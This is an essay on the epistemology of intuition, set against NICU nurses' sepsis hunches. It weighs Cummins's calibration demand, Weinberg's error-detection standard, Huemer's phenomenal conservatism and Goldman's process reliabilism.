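# Can intuition be justified without appeal to reason?

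## What the question asks

Intuition is judgement that comes to mind without conscious inference, often on grounds that the person judging cannot state. People rely on it in medicine, chess, speaking their own language and deciding what is right or wrong. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what justifies trusting it. Some hold that an intuition deserves trust only once reasoning has shown that its source tends to be right. Others think it is enough for the source to be reliable, even if nobody has shown that it is. Some also appeal to past success, or to the idea that natural selection would not have left people with badly misleading faculties. The dispute belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to psychology, where researchers have tested when quick judgements are accurate.

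### The nurses

Sepsis is an infection that spreads through the bloodstream, and premature babies have little defence against it. A blood culture will detect it, but the test takes twenty-four hours. The psychologist Gary Klein explains in *The Power of Intuition* (2004) that by then the baby may be beyond help. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could identify infants with these infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not describe how they did it.

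The interviewers took the nurses back through particular incidents and probed what each had noticed, rather than pressing them for general rules. According to Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the interviewers identified a range of cues and patterns this way. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A companion study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

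Klein describes one such nurse, whom he calls Darlene, who had worked in neonatal intensive care for six years. Near the end of a night shift she walked past a premature girl in the care of a trainee, Linda, and thought that the baby "just looked funny". Looking closer, she saw that a heel prick from a routine blood sample was still bleeding, the skin was mottled and the belly was a little rounded. The chart showed that the baby's temperature had dropped steadily over the shift. Linda had seen nearly all of this. She had turned up the incubator's heat four times, since each temperature reading was low but within the normal range, and she had put every other sign down to a harmless cause: a clumsy heel prick, sleepiness or an immature gut. Darlene woke the duty physician, who ordered antibiotics without waiting for the culture. A day later the culture confirmed sepsis.

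By the time Darlene picked up the telephone, she could list her reasons. Her intuition came earlier, when she glanced and thought that something was wrong but had no reasons to cite. The simplest form of the puzzle is whether she was justified in thinking so at that moment.

Darlene's story, which Klein chose to illustrate why intuition is important, is a single success. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, applied the same interview method to a different illness, necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of the bowel dies. She asked 19 nurses for a hunch that proved correct, a hunch that proved wrong, and a case they had missed. These remembered incidents still do not give a success rate, because nobody counted the babies who looked wrong to a nurse and turned out to be well. Managers had nominated the 14 highly experienced nurses in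 the sample as experts, and to Militello's surprise, their strategies differed little from those of the five newer nurses, who averaged two years in intensive care. The interviews are good evidence about what the nurses were responding to, but these studies do not establish how often the nurses were right.

### Hunches, rules of thumb and principles

Herbert Simon, who studied how chess masters think, defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory, which fits Darlene well. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2023) similarly defines an intuition as a feeling that draws on long experience, appears quickly in consciousness and has an unconscious rationale. Such definitions suit the study of experts, but they settle part of the dispute in advance, because a hunch with no experience behind it no longer counts as an intuition. It is safer here to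 define an intuition more broadly, as any judgement, or any sense that something is true, that comes to mind without conscious inference and whose grounds the person often cannot state. This definition covers a gambler's feeling about the next spin of the wheel as well as Darlene's glance, and leaves open whether either deserves trust.

A person can also have an intuition without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) illustrates this with an optical illusion in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, someone who has worked out which of several plausible statements in a paradox must be false may find that it still seems true. Trusting an intuition is therefore a further step, and the question is whether that step needs support from reason.

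A heuristic, by contrast, is a simple rule of judgement that ignores some of the available information and that people may follow consciously or not. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, discusses an experiment in which experienced burglars and experienced police officers judged which houses were worth burgling. Both groups appeared to follow a heuristic called take-the-best, which means going through the cues in order of importance and deciding on the first one that separates the options. Novices weighed the cues and added them up. The two experienced groups brought different knowledge to the same rule, since the burglars relied on whether the house had an alarm and the police on how easily someone could get in by the ground floor. Klein thinks the rule leaves out much of the skill, such as seeing that a half-open window on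 the second floor is within reach of a tall burglar. On this view, an expert's hunch comes from a large store of particular patterns, whereas a heuristic is a general rule that a beginner can learn. Gigerenzer sees less of a gap, since he thinks unconscious heuristics produce good intuitions.

An intuitive judgement can turn into a reasoned one. Militello drew up something close to a written rule from interviews with the nurses. If a baby has one or two early signs in the gut, such as a growing girth, the nurse should keep watch. If there are two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change of colour, the nurse should usually call a doctor or the charge nurse. If there are late signs, such as a hard abdomen, the nurse should get help at once. But the list of signs still includes the "look of the baby", which no one had managed to break down further.

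Philosophers usually mean a third thing by intuition, the sense that a principle or a verdict is true. It seems true that a square cannot have five sides, and that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. In one example, a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing one healthy visitor and sharing out the organs, and most readers find it obvious that the surgeon must not. Philosophers treat that reaction as evidence against the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the hunches of nurses and firefighters aside as a different kind of state. They are also easier to check. A laboratory result arrived a day after Darlene's glance, but no result ever arrives to test the verdict about the surgeon. Evidence that nurses' hunches are accurate therefore doesn't carry over to moral or philosophical intuitions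 without much further argument.

Psychologists often distinguish System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and takes little effort, from System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. Daniel Kahneman made the labels famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). They refer to styles of processing, not separate parts of the brain. Intuition overlaps with System 1 but isn't identical to it, as Klein notes. Reading a familiar word, for example, is automatic but isn't a hunch. Tasks can also become automatic with practice. People learn to tie their shoelaces in deliberate steps, and eventually can't do it well while thinking about it. Gigerenzer objects that the distinction has encouraged psychologists to equate fast thinking with error and slow thinking with rationality, largely on the basis of experiments that gave students unfamiliar tasks. Whether or not that is fair to Kahneman,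 the labels themselves don't imply that either kind of thinking is more accurate.

### Being justified and showing it

Reason here means explicit thinking whose grounds can be stated, including logic, probability and statistical testing. A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. If eight in ten of one nurse's alarms are correct and only three in ten of another's are, the first nurse's alarms are more reliable, even if no one has kept count. A belief is justified if a person is right to hold it, given the aim of believing what is true.

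That last clause excludes many cases in which someone is justified in acting on a possibility but not in believing it. Suppose Darlene had put the chance of infection at only one in five. She would not have been justified in believing that the baby was infected, but she might still have been justified in waking the physician, because a day's delay could kill the baby and an unnecessary dose of antibiotic probably would not.

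Being justified is also different from being able to show it. Before the interviews, the nurses could show very little. If justification requires showing it, they had rescued every baby until then on an unjustified belief, and the interviewers gave them a justification. It seems more natural to say that the interviewers uncovered something that was already there, though what exactly was there is in dispute. Someone can also show a justification without having had one when they decided. Gigerenzer asked the principal of a large consulting firm how much of its work with customers consisted of justifying decisions they had already made. On condition of anonymity, he said more than half. This is one man's estimate, but it describes a familiar practice, in which managers collect impressive reasons that had nothing to do with why they made up their minds.

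Internalists hold that justification depends only on what the believer can become aware of by reflection. Externalists hold that it can also depend on facts the believer cannot discover that way. Suppose Darlene has a colleague with equally long service, equal confidence and equally vivid memories of having been right. The colleague's hunches, however, vary with how noisy the ward is, and she remembers her record as better than it was because she forgets her false alarms. Neither woman can tell by reflection which of the two she is. An externalist can say that Darlene's belief is justified and her colleague's is not, since only Darlene's responds to signs of infection. (Process reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, holds that justification depends on whether the process that produced the belief is reliable.) An internalist must say that either both beliefs are justified or neither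 is.

Internalists can still count the nurses' hunches as justified. A strict internalist will require Darlene to have some reason to think that her hunches are reliable. A more lenient one may say that her awareness that the baby looks ill to her is enough until she learns something to the contrary. Some philosophers hold that a trained person can simply see that a child is ill, much as anyone can see that something is red. If they are right, Darlene's judgment is closer to perception than to guesswork. The phrase "by reflection" is also hard to apply here. Militello's interviews lasted between an hour and a half and two hours, with a trained questioner and a timeline of events. It is not obvious whether cues that surface only with that sort of help were within the nurse's reach all along.

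### The regress of reasons

Suppose now that the physician on the telephone keeps asking why. Darlene thinks the baby is infected because it looks the way infected babies look. She thinks they look like that because she remembers several. She trusts her memory because the charts bear it out, and the charts because the laboratory is competent. Every answer invites the same question again. Philosophers have turned the difficulty into an argument, known as the regress argument, which has its roots in ancient Greek scepticism:

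1. A belief is justified only if the believer has a reason for it.
2. A reason can justify a belief only if it is itself a justified belief.
3. So behind every justified belief there is another, and behind that one another again.
4. The series must therefore go on for ever, return to a belief that has already occurred in it, or stop at a belief with no reason behind it.

Each of these outcomes faces an objection. A few philosophers, called infinitists, accept the endless series, but it is hard to see how anyone could have worked through one, and critics reply that the justification then never arrives. Coherentists accept a kind of circle, in which beliefs support one another as a web. They argue that a large body of beliefs would be unlikely to fit together so well if it were false, but the statements in a careful novel can fit together without any of them being true. Foundationalists choose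 the stopping point and reject one of the opening premises, because they hold that some beliefs need no further belief to support them. For example, a person who sees a light come on in a dark room can rely on the experience itself, which is not another claim in need of proof. Foundationalists still have to explain how a proper stopping point differs from an arbitrary one. The sceptic keeps all the premises and concludes that no belief is justified.

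Anyone who rejects scepticism will probably end up trusting something without an independent argument for it. This applies to reason as much as to intuition, since any proof that logic is reliable has to use logic. The regress casts doubt on the demand that every source of belief be justified by another source, but it does not justify trusting hunches in general. A hospital could compare Darlene's quick impressions with laboratory tests, which do not depend on them. Someone might therefore accept eyesight, memory and elementary logic without proof and still insist on proof for the intuitions of nurses.

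### Three readings

The question of whether intuition can be justified without appeal to reason has at least three meanings, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

- The personal demand: must the person judging have reasons to think the judgement reliable? If so, Darlene needs something like a memory of past cases that she is entitled to rely on, and a nurse who had the same skill but no idea that she had it would not be justified.
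- The public demand: must somebody have such reasons? A researcher or a hospital could meet this one on her behalf, and she need never hear about it.
- The explanatory demand: must there be an explanation, in terms of rational norms, of why the judgement succeeds? An example would be a demonstration that the weight she gives to a falling temperature and a bleeding heel comes close to what the laws of probability would recommend, given how often those signs accompany infection.

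Suppose a hospital follows up 200 of a nurse's alarms, the laboratory confirms 160 of them, and the hospital files the result without telling her. The hospital now has a reason to trust her alarms, which meets the public demand, but she does not have that reason, so the personal demand is unmet. No one has yet explained why her alarms are usually right, either. If interviewers found out which signs set them off, they would have a causal explanation, but it would not meet the explanatory demand, because a list of triggers does not show that responding to them in that way is a good method of inference. The list alone would not meet the public or personal demand either, because a reason to trust the signs has to come from how often they occur with infection.

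The demands also differ in what follows from rejecting them. An externalist can reject the personal demand and say that Darlene was justified at first glance, without any thought of her own reliability. The same externalist can consistently want the hospital to count how often nurses' hunches are right before it allows them to start antibiotics on a hunch.

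## Must a source of judgement be proved reliable before it is trusted?

A hospital might count how often a nurse's alarms are correct before it lets her start antibiotics on a hunch, just as it would check the readings of a new instrument. Some philosophers think that every intuition should have to pass such a test. In the best-known argument for this view, *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) concluded that the intuitions philosophers rely on cannot pass it and have no value as evidence.

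### Galileo's telescope

When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents asked whether the telescope itself had produced them. Cummins thought the question was fair and the right response obvious. One points the telescope at objects whose size, shape, distance and colour one already knows, and sees what distortions it introduces. This is calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument about intuition as follows:

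1. A person is justified in believing what a source indicates only if that person has independent justification for thinking the source reliable.
2. Nobody has independent justification for thinking that intuitions are reliable.
3. So nobody is justified in believing what intuitions indicate.

The opening premise can be called the calibration demand. It is a strict form of the personal demand because it requires the believer's reasons for trusting a source to come from outside that source.

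Cummins supported the other premise by asking what a test of philosophical intuition would require. Irikefe (2024), in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, finds four conditions in Cummins's paper. The answers used for checking must concern the right subject, such as knowledge or justice. They must not come from intuition. They must not come from any other source that still needs calibrating, which rules out the intuitions of experts. They must also go beyond the cases on which everybody already agrees, because a test on those would teach nothing. Cummins thought that only a finished theory of the subject, accepted for its simplicity and fruitfulness, could meet all four conditions. But anyone who had such a theory could get the answers from it and would no longer need intuitions. Cummins therefore wrote that philosophical intuition is useless, because "it can be calibrated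 only when it is not needed".

He also suspected that these intuitions come from theories that philosophers hold without realising it, and that the theories are probably wrong. If so, a philosopher can always dismiss an opponent's intuition as the product of a bad theory, and the opponent cannot show otherwise.

As the philosopher Edouard Machery has pointed out, however, people could test Galileo's telescope on towers but not on lunar craters, and Galileo's opponent Martin Horky used this against him. Trusting the moon observations meant assuming that the telescope worked the same way at both distances. People also knew the size and colour of the towers by looking at them. If eyesight needs calibrating too, the test of the telescope fails Cummins's third condition.

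### Does the demand apply to every source?

If the calibration demand applies to every source, the regress of reasons returns, because each source needs another to check it. Either this makes justified belief impossible, and intuition is no worse off than eyesight or memory, or some source can justify beliefs without an independent check, and the demand is false. In either case, Cummins has not found a fault peculiar to intuition.

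Irikefe uses an eye test to illustrate the difficulty of proving a source reliable before trusting it. An ophthalmologist asks a patient to read a chart and judges the patient's sight normal, but that judgement depends on the ophthalmologist's own eyes. If a colleague has tested those, someone must have tested the colleague's. One reply is that the senses can check one another, since a person can touch what she sees, whereas intuition does not divide into separate senses. Irikefe answers that this still uses one uncalibrated source to test another, like checking a platinum thermometer against a mercury one that nobody has tested.

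That is correct as an objection to Cummins's conditions, but it understates what two untested thermometers can show. If neither responded to temperature and each gave one of twenty readings at random, they would agree about once in twenty trials, and ten times in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. A long run of agreement is therefore good evidence that both are responding to something, unless they share a fault, and we can get this evidence without certifying either thermometer first. Perception has a great deal of this kind of support, and a critic of intuition can reasonably ask how much intuition has.

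The calibration demand also needs support. It is a claim about what justifies belief, so nobody can confirm it by observation. Philosophers usually test such claims by considering examples and asking whether the result seems right. Someone who accepts the demand on that basis is relying on an intuition about justification, yet the argument's conclusion implies that intuitions justify nothing. The premises could still be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could justifiably believe the conclusion on this basis. A critic might avoid the problem by attacking only some intuitions, such as moral ones, and accepting intuitions about justification, but would then need a reason for treating the two differently.

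The demand that a source be proved reliable before it is trusted is much more plausible for sources that depend on other sources, as scientific instruments do. A nurse's trained hunch is arguably such a source, since it depends on eyesight and memory, so a hospital can require a check on it without starting a regress.

### What would check a verdict about knowledge?

We can check Darlene's glance against the laboratory culture. Compare that with judgements about a case that philosophers have used in experiments. Paul Jones telephones a hospital to ask about his wife, Mary, and learns that it has a patient called Mary Jones. He concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a stranger with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack on her way home and is in another hospital. His belief is true and he had a good reason for it, but most people say that he doesn't know that his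 wife is in hospital. Edmund Gettier published the first well-known examples of this type in 1963, and many philosophers took them to refute the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

Experiments cannot confirm that verdict. People can use their senses to find out where Mary Jones is, but not whether her husband's true belief amounts to knowledge. Counting the survivors would not show whether the surgeon may kill the visitor, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely accepts Cummins's claim that intuitions of this sort cannot be independently checked.

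This isolation also makes it difficult to show that such intuitions are usually wrong. A critic would need many cases in which something other than intuition had shown an intuition to be false, and few subjects can be judged both ways. Intuitions do sometimes conflict with each other. For example, it seems that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, and also that a single grain is not a heap, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain. At least one of the intuitions behind this puzzle must be mistaken. But most of a person's intuitions don't conflict like this, so paradoxes alone don't show that intuition is generally unreliable.

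A lack of detected errors does not show that a source of judgement is reliable either, since nobody would detect the errors of a faulty instrument that cannot be checked.

### A way to catch mistakes

In 2007, Jonathan Weinberg proposed a weaker requirement than proof of reliability in advance. He calls a source of evidence "hopeful" to the extent that people can detect and correct its errors. He argues that nobody should trust a source that badly lacks this quality, even if it is reliable. Perrin's *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard* lists the four features Weinberg looks for. The table gives Weinberg's view of eyesight and of philosophers' verdicts, with the nurses added for comparison.

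| Feature | Eyesight | Nurses' hunches about infection | Verdicts on imagined cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources can corroborate it | Touch, hearing, successful predictions | Blood culture | Perhaps none outside philosophy |
| Results agree within and between people | Largely | Nurses at two hospitals responded to similar cues | Early studies reported differences between cultures |
| People can tell when it is likely to fail | Darkness, fog, glare | Largely unknown, since nobody counted the false alarms | Unclear, especially for far-fetched cases |
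| There is an account of how it works | Detailed | Partial, from interviews | Very little |

Weinberg objects to how philosophers use intuition, not to intuition itself. He thinks that logic and mathematics use it well, because mathematicians regularly check one sort of intuition against another. Philosophers have fewer ways to check theirs. In *What's epistemology for?*, Weinberg (2006) complains that when one philosopher has the intuition that a claim is true and another has the intuition that it is false, they can do little except accuse each other of being captives of their theories. He doesn't ask philosophers to certify every intuition before using it. In *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy*, he asks only that they borrow some methods from the sciences for finding their own biases.

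Perrin objects that perception fails the test as well. Lucy sees a fire engine as red, and Jimmy, who is colour-blind, sees it as rusty brown. If a source must produce complete agreement, eyesight fails, and any lower threshold, such as 75 per cent, is arbitrary. But Weinberg's definition is a matter of degree and needs no cut-off. The example also supports his view, because people can detect and explain colour blindness. Perrin's point about the last row of the table is stronger. People were right to trust their eyes long before anybody could explain vision, so an explanation can't be a necessary condition of trust. It seems better to treat the four features as considerations that add up.

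Perrin also argues that moral intuitions corroborate one another. The intuition that it is wrong to kill innocent people at random, for example, fits well with the intuition that persons matter. How strongly this agreement supports the intuitions depends on where they come from. If both came from the same upbringing, their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct, because a single error in that upbringing could have produced both.

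### Irikefe's answer to the sceptics

Weinberg later looked for a more realistic form of calibration with four colleagues, including Crowley. *Intuition & Calibration* (2012) builds on Cummins's argument but criticises him for overlooking the possibility of extrapolation. An investigator can check an instrument on part of its range, then use a theory of how it works to justify trusting it on the rest. Galileo's supporters needed to do roughly this in moving from towers to the moon. Philosophers might start from the easy judgements of daily life, such as that a colleague knows the shop is shut. But the group thought that nobody had a theory that would extend trust from these judgements to the cases philosophers argue about, and concluded that no good method of calibration was yet available.

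Irikefe thinks the theory exists. When people consider Paul Jones, they use the same ability they use to judge what their friends know, so its reliability in daily life gives some reason to expect it to be reliable here. He limits this claim to cases that could easily happen in the world as it is, even if they rarely do. Winning a lottery is improbable, for example, but only a few balls need to fall differently for a losing ticket to win. The limit allows the hospital case but excludes one in which rays from outer space give a man a brain lesion that makes him believe, correctly, that he has a brain lesion. Even for realistic cases, Irikefe defers to experiments.

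The experiments he cites offer encouraging evidence that people agree in their verdicts. A 2001 study reported that people from different cultures disagreed about a Gettier case, but later studies did not find this difference. In the largest, researchers presented the hospital case in 23 countries and 17 languages, and roughly 70 to 90 per cent of participants gave the usual verdict. He also reports failed attempts to replicate the finding that seeing an example first changes people's verdicts on another well-known case.

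Irikefe's evidence about names is less reassuring. Suppose a man is famous for something that somebody else did. When people use his name, do they refer to him or to the person who did the work? In a 2004 study, 56.5 per cent of Western participants chose the famous man, against 31.5 per cent of Chinese participants. A later team suspected that ambiguous wording explained the low figures in East Asian languages. In Japanese, 30.6 per cent of 111 people chose the famous man with the old wording, and 50 per cent of 110 with clearer wording. Irikefe concludes that the cultural difference has not held up. But if the question has a single right answer, half of the people who read the clearer version got it wrong, so similar percentages in two cultures would not show that either culture's judgements are reliable.

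Even 90 per cent agreement shows accuracy only if the majority is right, so the support for everyday judgements matters a great deal. Avner Baz, another critic of the philosophers' method, argues that everyday uses of "know" have consequences. If someone says a colleague knows the way, and the colleague leads everybody to the wrong building, people will complain. A philosopher who misjudges an imagined case risks only "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus".

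Irikefe replies that consequences don't always make people accurate. In a survey of almost 700 American adults, 15 per cent of Donald Trump's voters said that a half-empty photograph of his inauguration showed more people than a photograph of Barack Obama's. Only 3 per cent of non-voters said so. Irikefe adds that answers to imagined cases are connected with attitudes in ordinary life. In one study, people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several also tended to be more lenient about dishonesty in business. The correlation was 0.25, so one measure accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

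Neither finding quite answers Baz. The survey shows that loyalty can override plain evidence, but anyone who doubts the result can still count the people in the photographs. And a link between two sets of moral attitudes doesn't show that either set is correct. The usual verdict on Paul Jones does have some practical support. Anyone who took his word and drove to the hospital he had called would find a stranger in the bed. If we say that people know things partly to identify good informants, we have a reason not to say that he knows. That reason depends on what the concept of knowledge is for, and it doesn't obviously extend to the surgeon.

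### Trust as the starting point

Michael Huemer reverses the burden of proof by holding that people may take things to be as they seem until they have a reason for doubt. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer (2007) states that if a proposition seems true to someone, and they have no such reasons ("defeaters"), they thereby have at least some justification for believing it.

"Seems" covers sight, memory, awareness of one's own feelings, and intuition. A seeming is neither a belief nor just an inclination to believe. Wanting to go to heaven may incline a man to believe he will, even if it doesn't seem true to him. "Thereby" means that the seeming itself provides the justification, so S needn't argue from the premise that something seems true. Huemer added "at least some degree" to allow for weak and wavering impressions, which don't justify full belief.

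A defeater is information that takes away the justification a belief would otherwise have. It may be evidence that the belief is false, as when a stick looks bent in water but feels straight. Or it may be evidence that the appearance is a poor guide, as when someone learns that a red-looking object is under a red lamp. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

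On this view, Darlene had some justification for thinking the baby ill as soon as the baby looked ill to her. She didn't need a record of past successes. Her colleague, whose hunches vary with the noise on the ward, gets just as much justification from an equally clear impression, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. Huemer is an internalist who rejects the personal demand.

Laurence BonJour objected that Huemer had given no reason to think that beliefs formed from how things seem are likely to be true. Huemer replies that the objection assumes what is in dispute. If a belief can be justified without a further reason, that presumably includes a reason for thinking it likely to be true. BonJour had used this reply himself to defend intuition, though he would not extend it to eyesight. Huemer adds that his principle can itself supply a reason. It seems to him that there is a table in front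 of him, that two and two make four, and that these things are true, so it seems to him that his seemings are mostly accurate. The noise-sensitive nurse could say the same about her hunches, so it is doubtful how much such a circular argument can prove.

### Do the critics defeat themselves?

George Bealer argued that people who reject intuition altogether undermine their own position. To build any theory of knowledge they must decide what counts as an observation, an explanation or a valid argument, and he thinks they can do so only by intuition. If intuitions are not evidence, their theory has no justification. Huemer's argument is more general, since it covers seemings of every kind:

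1. People's beliefs rest on how things seem to them, apart from special cases such as self-deception and leaps of faith.
2. A belief is justified only if what it rests on is a source of justification.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that they are not.

Huemer illustrates the middle step with the example of Henry, who understands compelling arguments for evolution but is too stubborn to accept them. Then his tarot reader tells him that evolution is true, and he believes her. Henry had good grounds for the belief all along, but his belief doesn't rest on them, so it is unjustified.

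A critic could answer that only some seemings justify beliefs. BonJour, for example, trusts an intuition only if it presents its content as something that must be true. Huemer replies that any such extra condition has to make a difference to what people believe. People believe that one and two make three because it seems true, and would even if they had no concept of necessity. He uses the same reply against reliabilists. A brain in a vat, fed experiences exactly like an ordinary person's, would believe what that person believes for the same reason, which is that things seem that way. Reliability plays no separate part in producing the belief, so Huemer concludes that a reliabilist must count the ordinary person's beliefs as unjustified too.

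This argument overlooks the possibility that justification depends on background conditions. A match lights only if there is oxygen in the room, but the person who strikes it need not do anything with the oxygen. Similarly, a seeming might justify a belief only if it came from a reliable process, even though the belief rests on the seeming and not on any thought about reliability. Peter Markie has raised an objection of this kind. Huemer acknowledges it in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* and refers to a reply he has made elsewhere. If background conditions can matter in this way, the argument works against people who think that no seeming ever justifies a belief, but it doesn't show that every undefeated seeming does. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments*, Mizrahi (2014) raises a different objection, that supporters of rival theories can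 construct their own self-defeat arguments.

Showing that an argument against intuition is self-defeating may not be enough to rescue intuition. Silva (2015), in *Epistemically Self-defeating Arguments and Skepticism about Intuition*, considers a critic who argues that a source justifies beliefs only if it is reliable, that intuition is not reliable, and that it therefore justifies nothing. Suppose the critic's first claim depends on intuition, so that the argument undermines its own support. If there is still good reason to think that intuition is unreliable, that reason defeats the justification for everything intuition supports, and the defender cannot be justified in relying on intuition either.

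Suppose a man reads on a bottle that the drug he has just taken distorts eyesight. He used his eyes to read the label, so the more he believes the warning, the less he can trust his reading of it. But it would be absurd for him to conclude that his eyesight must be fine. Silva argues similarly that if there were undefeated reason to think intuition unreliable, and the critic's argument were also self-defeating, nobody would be justified in believing either that intuition is a source of justification or that it isn't. Though he doesn't claim that intuition is unreliable, he argues that its defenders have to address the evidence against it, and cannot dismiss that evidence by pointing out that their critics use intuition too.

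### Seemings with bad origins

Some objections to Huemer begin with a seeming that plainly deserves no trust. Markie imagines someone who looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, has the impression that it was planted on 24 April 1914. Michael Tooley imagines someone to whom it just seems that one religion is correct and that he should kill everyone who rejects it. If neither has a defeater, Huemer's principle gives both some justification for believing what seems true to them.

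Huemer accepts this but thinks it sounds worse than it is. Any normal adult has defeaters, since people know that nobody can see a tree's planting date and that religions conflict. Removing this knowledge from the story requires imagining a mind so strange that intuitions about it may be worthless. And having some justification for a belief doesn't mean having enough to act on it, especially to kill. Doubting intuitions about strange minds creates a problem for Huemer, though, because his own argument against reliabilism asks readers to judge the beliefs of a brain in a vat.

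In another, much less strange example of Markie's, two prospectors look at the same gold pebble. It looks like gold to one because he has been trained to recognise gold by sight, and to the other, a beginner, because he longs to be rich. Suppose the beginner has no idea that his wishes affect what he sees. Most people would say that only the trained man has good reason to believe the pebble is gold. Huemer can point out that the trained man has additional support if he remembers past successes. But if each man's only evidence is how the pebble looks to him, the principle applies equally to both.

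In Susanna Siegel's example, an unjustified belief produces its own evidence. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. Her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes that look as confirmation.

Prejudice can work in the same way. Suppose a security guard has absorbed a prejudice against young men from one part of town without noticing it. When one of them reaches into his coat for a phone, it looks to the guard as if he is hiding something. If the guard has never heard that prejudice can influence what people see, he seems to have no defeater, and the principle gives him some justification for his suspicion. A guard who had read about such effects would have less. This is an uncomfortable result, because ignorance of prejudice puts a prejudiced person in a better position. Huemer's supporters can answer that ignorance often does this, since a doctor who has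 no way of knowing about a drug's side effect can be justified in thinking the drug safe. But the doctor's belief didn't produce the evidence for it, whereas the guard's prejudice made the man look suspicious, and the guard may remember the incident as another reason to suspect such men.

Phenomenal conservatives have tried to explain why people judge such cases harshly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Skene thinks critics confuse the person with the belief. On his view, Jill is irrational, but her belief is rational given how Jack's face looks to her. Chris Tucker suggests that she has justification, but is to blame for her situation and lacks something else that knowledge requires. Huemer compares her to someone who doesn't realise that something she did earlier is making her hallucinate. It would be reasonable for that person to believe what she sees, however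 foolish the earlier act was. The comparison is persuasive for a single past mistake, but less so for Jill and the guard, because their unjustified beliefs are still shaping what they see.

A different difficulty arises if the guard does begin to wonder why the young man looks suspicious. Moretti argues in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness* that people can easily lose the justification that seemings provide, just by reflecting on them and speculating about their causes. That may be welcome in the guard's case, but good intuitions can lose their justification in the same way. Darlene, who noticed the baby near the end of a night shift, might have wondered whether she was just tired.

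Suppose a trained prospector is right about ninety of every hundred pebbles that look like gold to him, and a beginner is right about five. A buyer who knew these figures would trust the trained prospector and ignore the beginner. Huemer thinks the figures can affect what a prospector is justified in believing only once he has some inkling of them. Reliabilists think they matter even if nobody ever learns them.

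## Reliability as the source of justification

A buyer who trusts the trained prospector and ignores the beginner judges them by how often each is right. Process reliabilism makes this kind of reliability the basis of justification. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the theory its best-known form. Goldman wanted to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, without using terms such as "evidence" or "good reason", which need explaining as much as "justified" does.

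### Goldman's theory

Goldman first showed that the cause of a belief matters. Suppose Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of muddled reasoning. His belief could not have been false, yet nobody would call it justified. Goldman then compared the causes of good and bad beliefs. Confused reasoning, wishful thinking, hasty generalisation and "mere hunch or guesswork" often lead to error, whereas perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly lead to the truth. This suggested that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable belief-forming process.

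A process, in this sense, is a general way of turning inputs into beliefs. The inputs may be signals from the eyes, memories, wishes or other beliefs. The process has to be general because a single event in someone's brain happens only once, so it cannot be right 80 per cent of the time. With some hesitation, Goldman counted only what goes on inside the nervous system as part of the process, so Darlene's process doesn't include the baby or the laboratory.

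Goldman set no exact threshold for how often a reliable process must be right, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification has none. He didn't require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. Reasoning needs a different test, since even a faultless argument can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. A way of reasoning is "conditionally reliable" if it usually gives true conclusions when its premises are true, and its conclusions are justified only if the premises are justified too. Tracing a belief back through its premises eventually leads to processes such as eyesight, which don't take beliefs as inputs. This gives reliabilists an answer to the regress of reasons. The series stops at a belief with no reason behind it, and the stopping point isn't arbitrary if a reliable process produced that belief.

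The formula doesn't mention what the believer thinks about the process, so process reliabilism rejects the personal demand that Darlene have reasons to trust her own glances. It also rejects the public demand. A hospital that counts her alarms may learn that her beliefs are justified, but the counting doesn't justify them. Goldman added, however, that a defeater can take away a belief's justification.

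A belief can be justified even if the believer has forgotten the evidence for it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Sally reads in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy, and a year later remembers the fact but not where she learnt it. Her belief still seems justified. An internalist could say that her reason is now that her memory is usually right. But she would have that same reason if she had read the story in a worthless newspaper, and then her belief would seem much less justified, so how she got the belief still matters even though she has forgotten the source.

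None of this makes intuition trustworthy in general, and Goldman lists hunches among the faulty processes. But he also discusses how people see at once that a simple logical statement is true. Although this is very fast and nobody can break it into steps by introspection, he treats it as a process like any other and compares it with the mental operations of savants who cannot report how they calculate. A belief can therefore be justified even if it forms quickly and the believer cannot state its grounds. A reliabilist still has to assess Darlene's glances and the gambler's feelings separately, even if people call both hunches.

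### What speaks for the theory

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, thinks one of reliabilism's main attractions is the link it makes between justification and truth. People want their beliefs to be both true and justified, and it would be odd if these aims were unrelated. On the reliabilist view, people who form justified beliefs form them in ways that tend to reach the truth.

Evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified if the person's evidence supports it, can claim a similar link, because a well-supported belief is probably true given the evidence. Beddor replies that the link may be weak. If a person's evidence consists only of how things seem to them, they could follow it perfectly and still nearly always be wrong.

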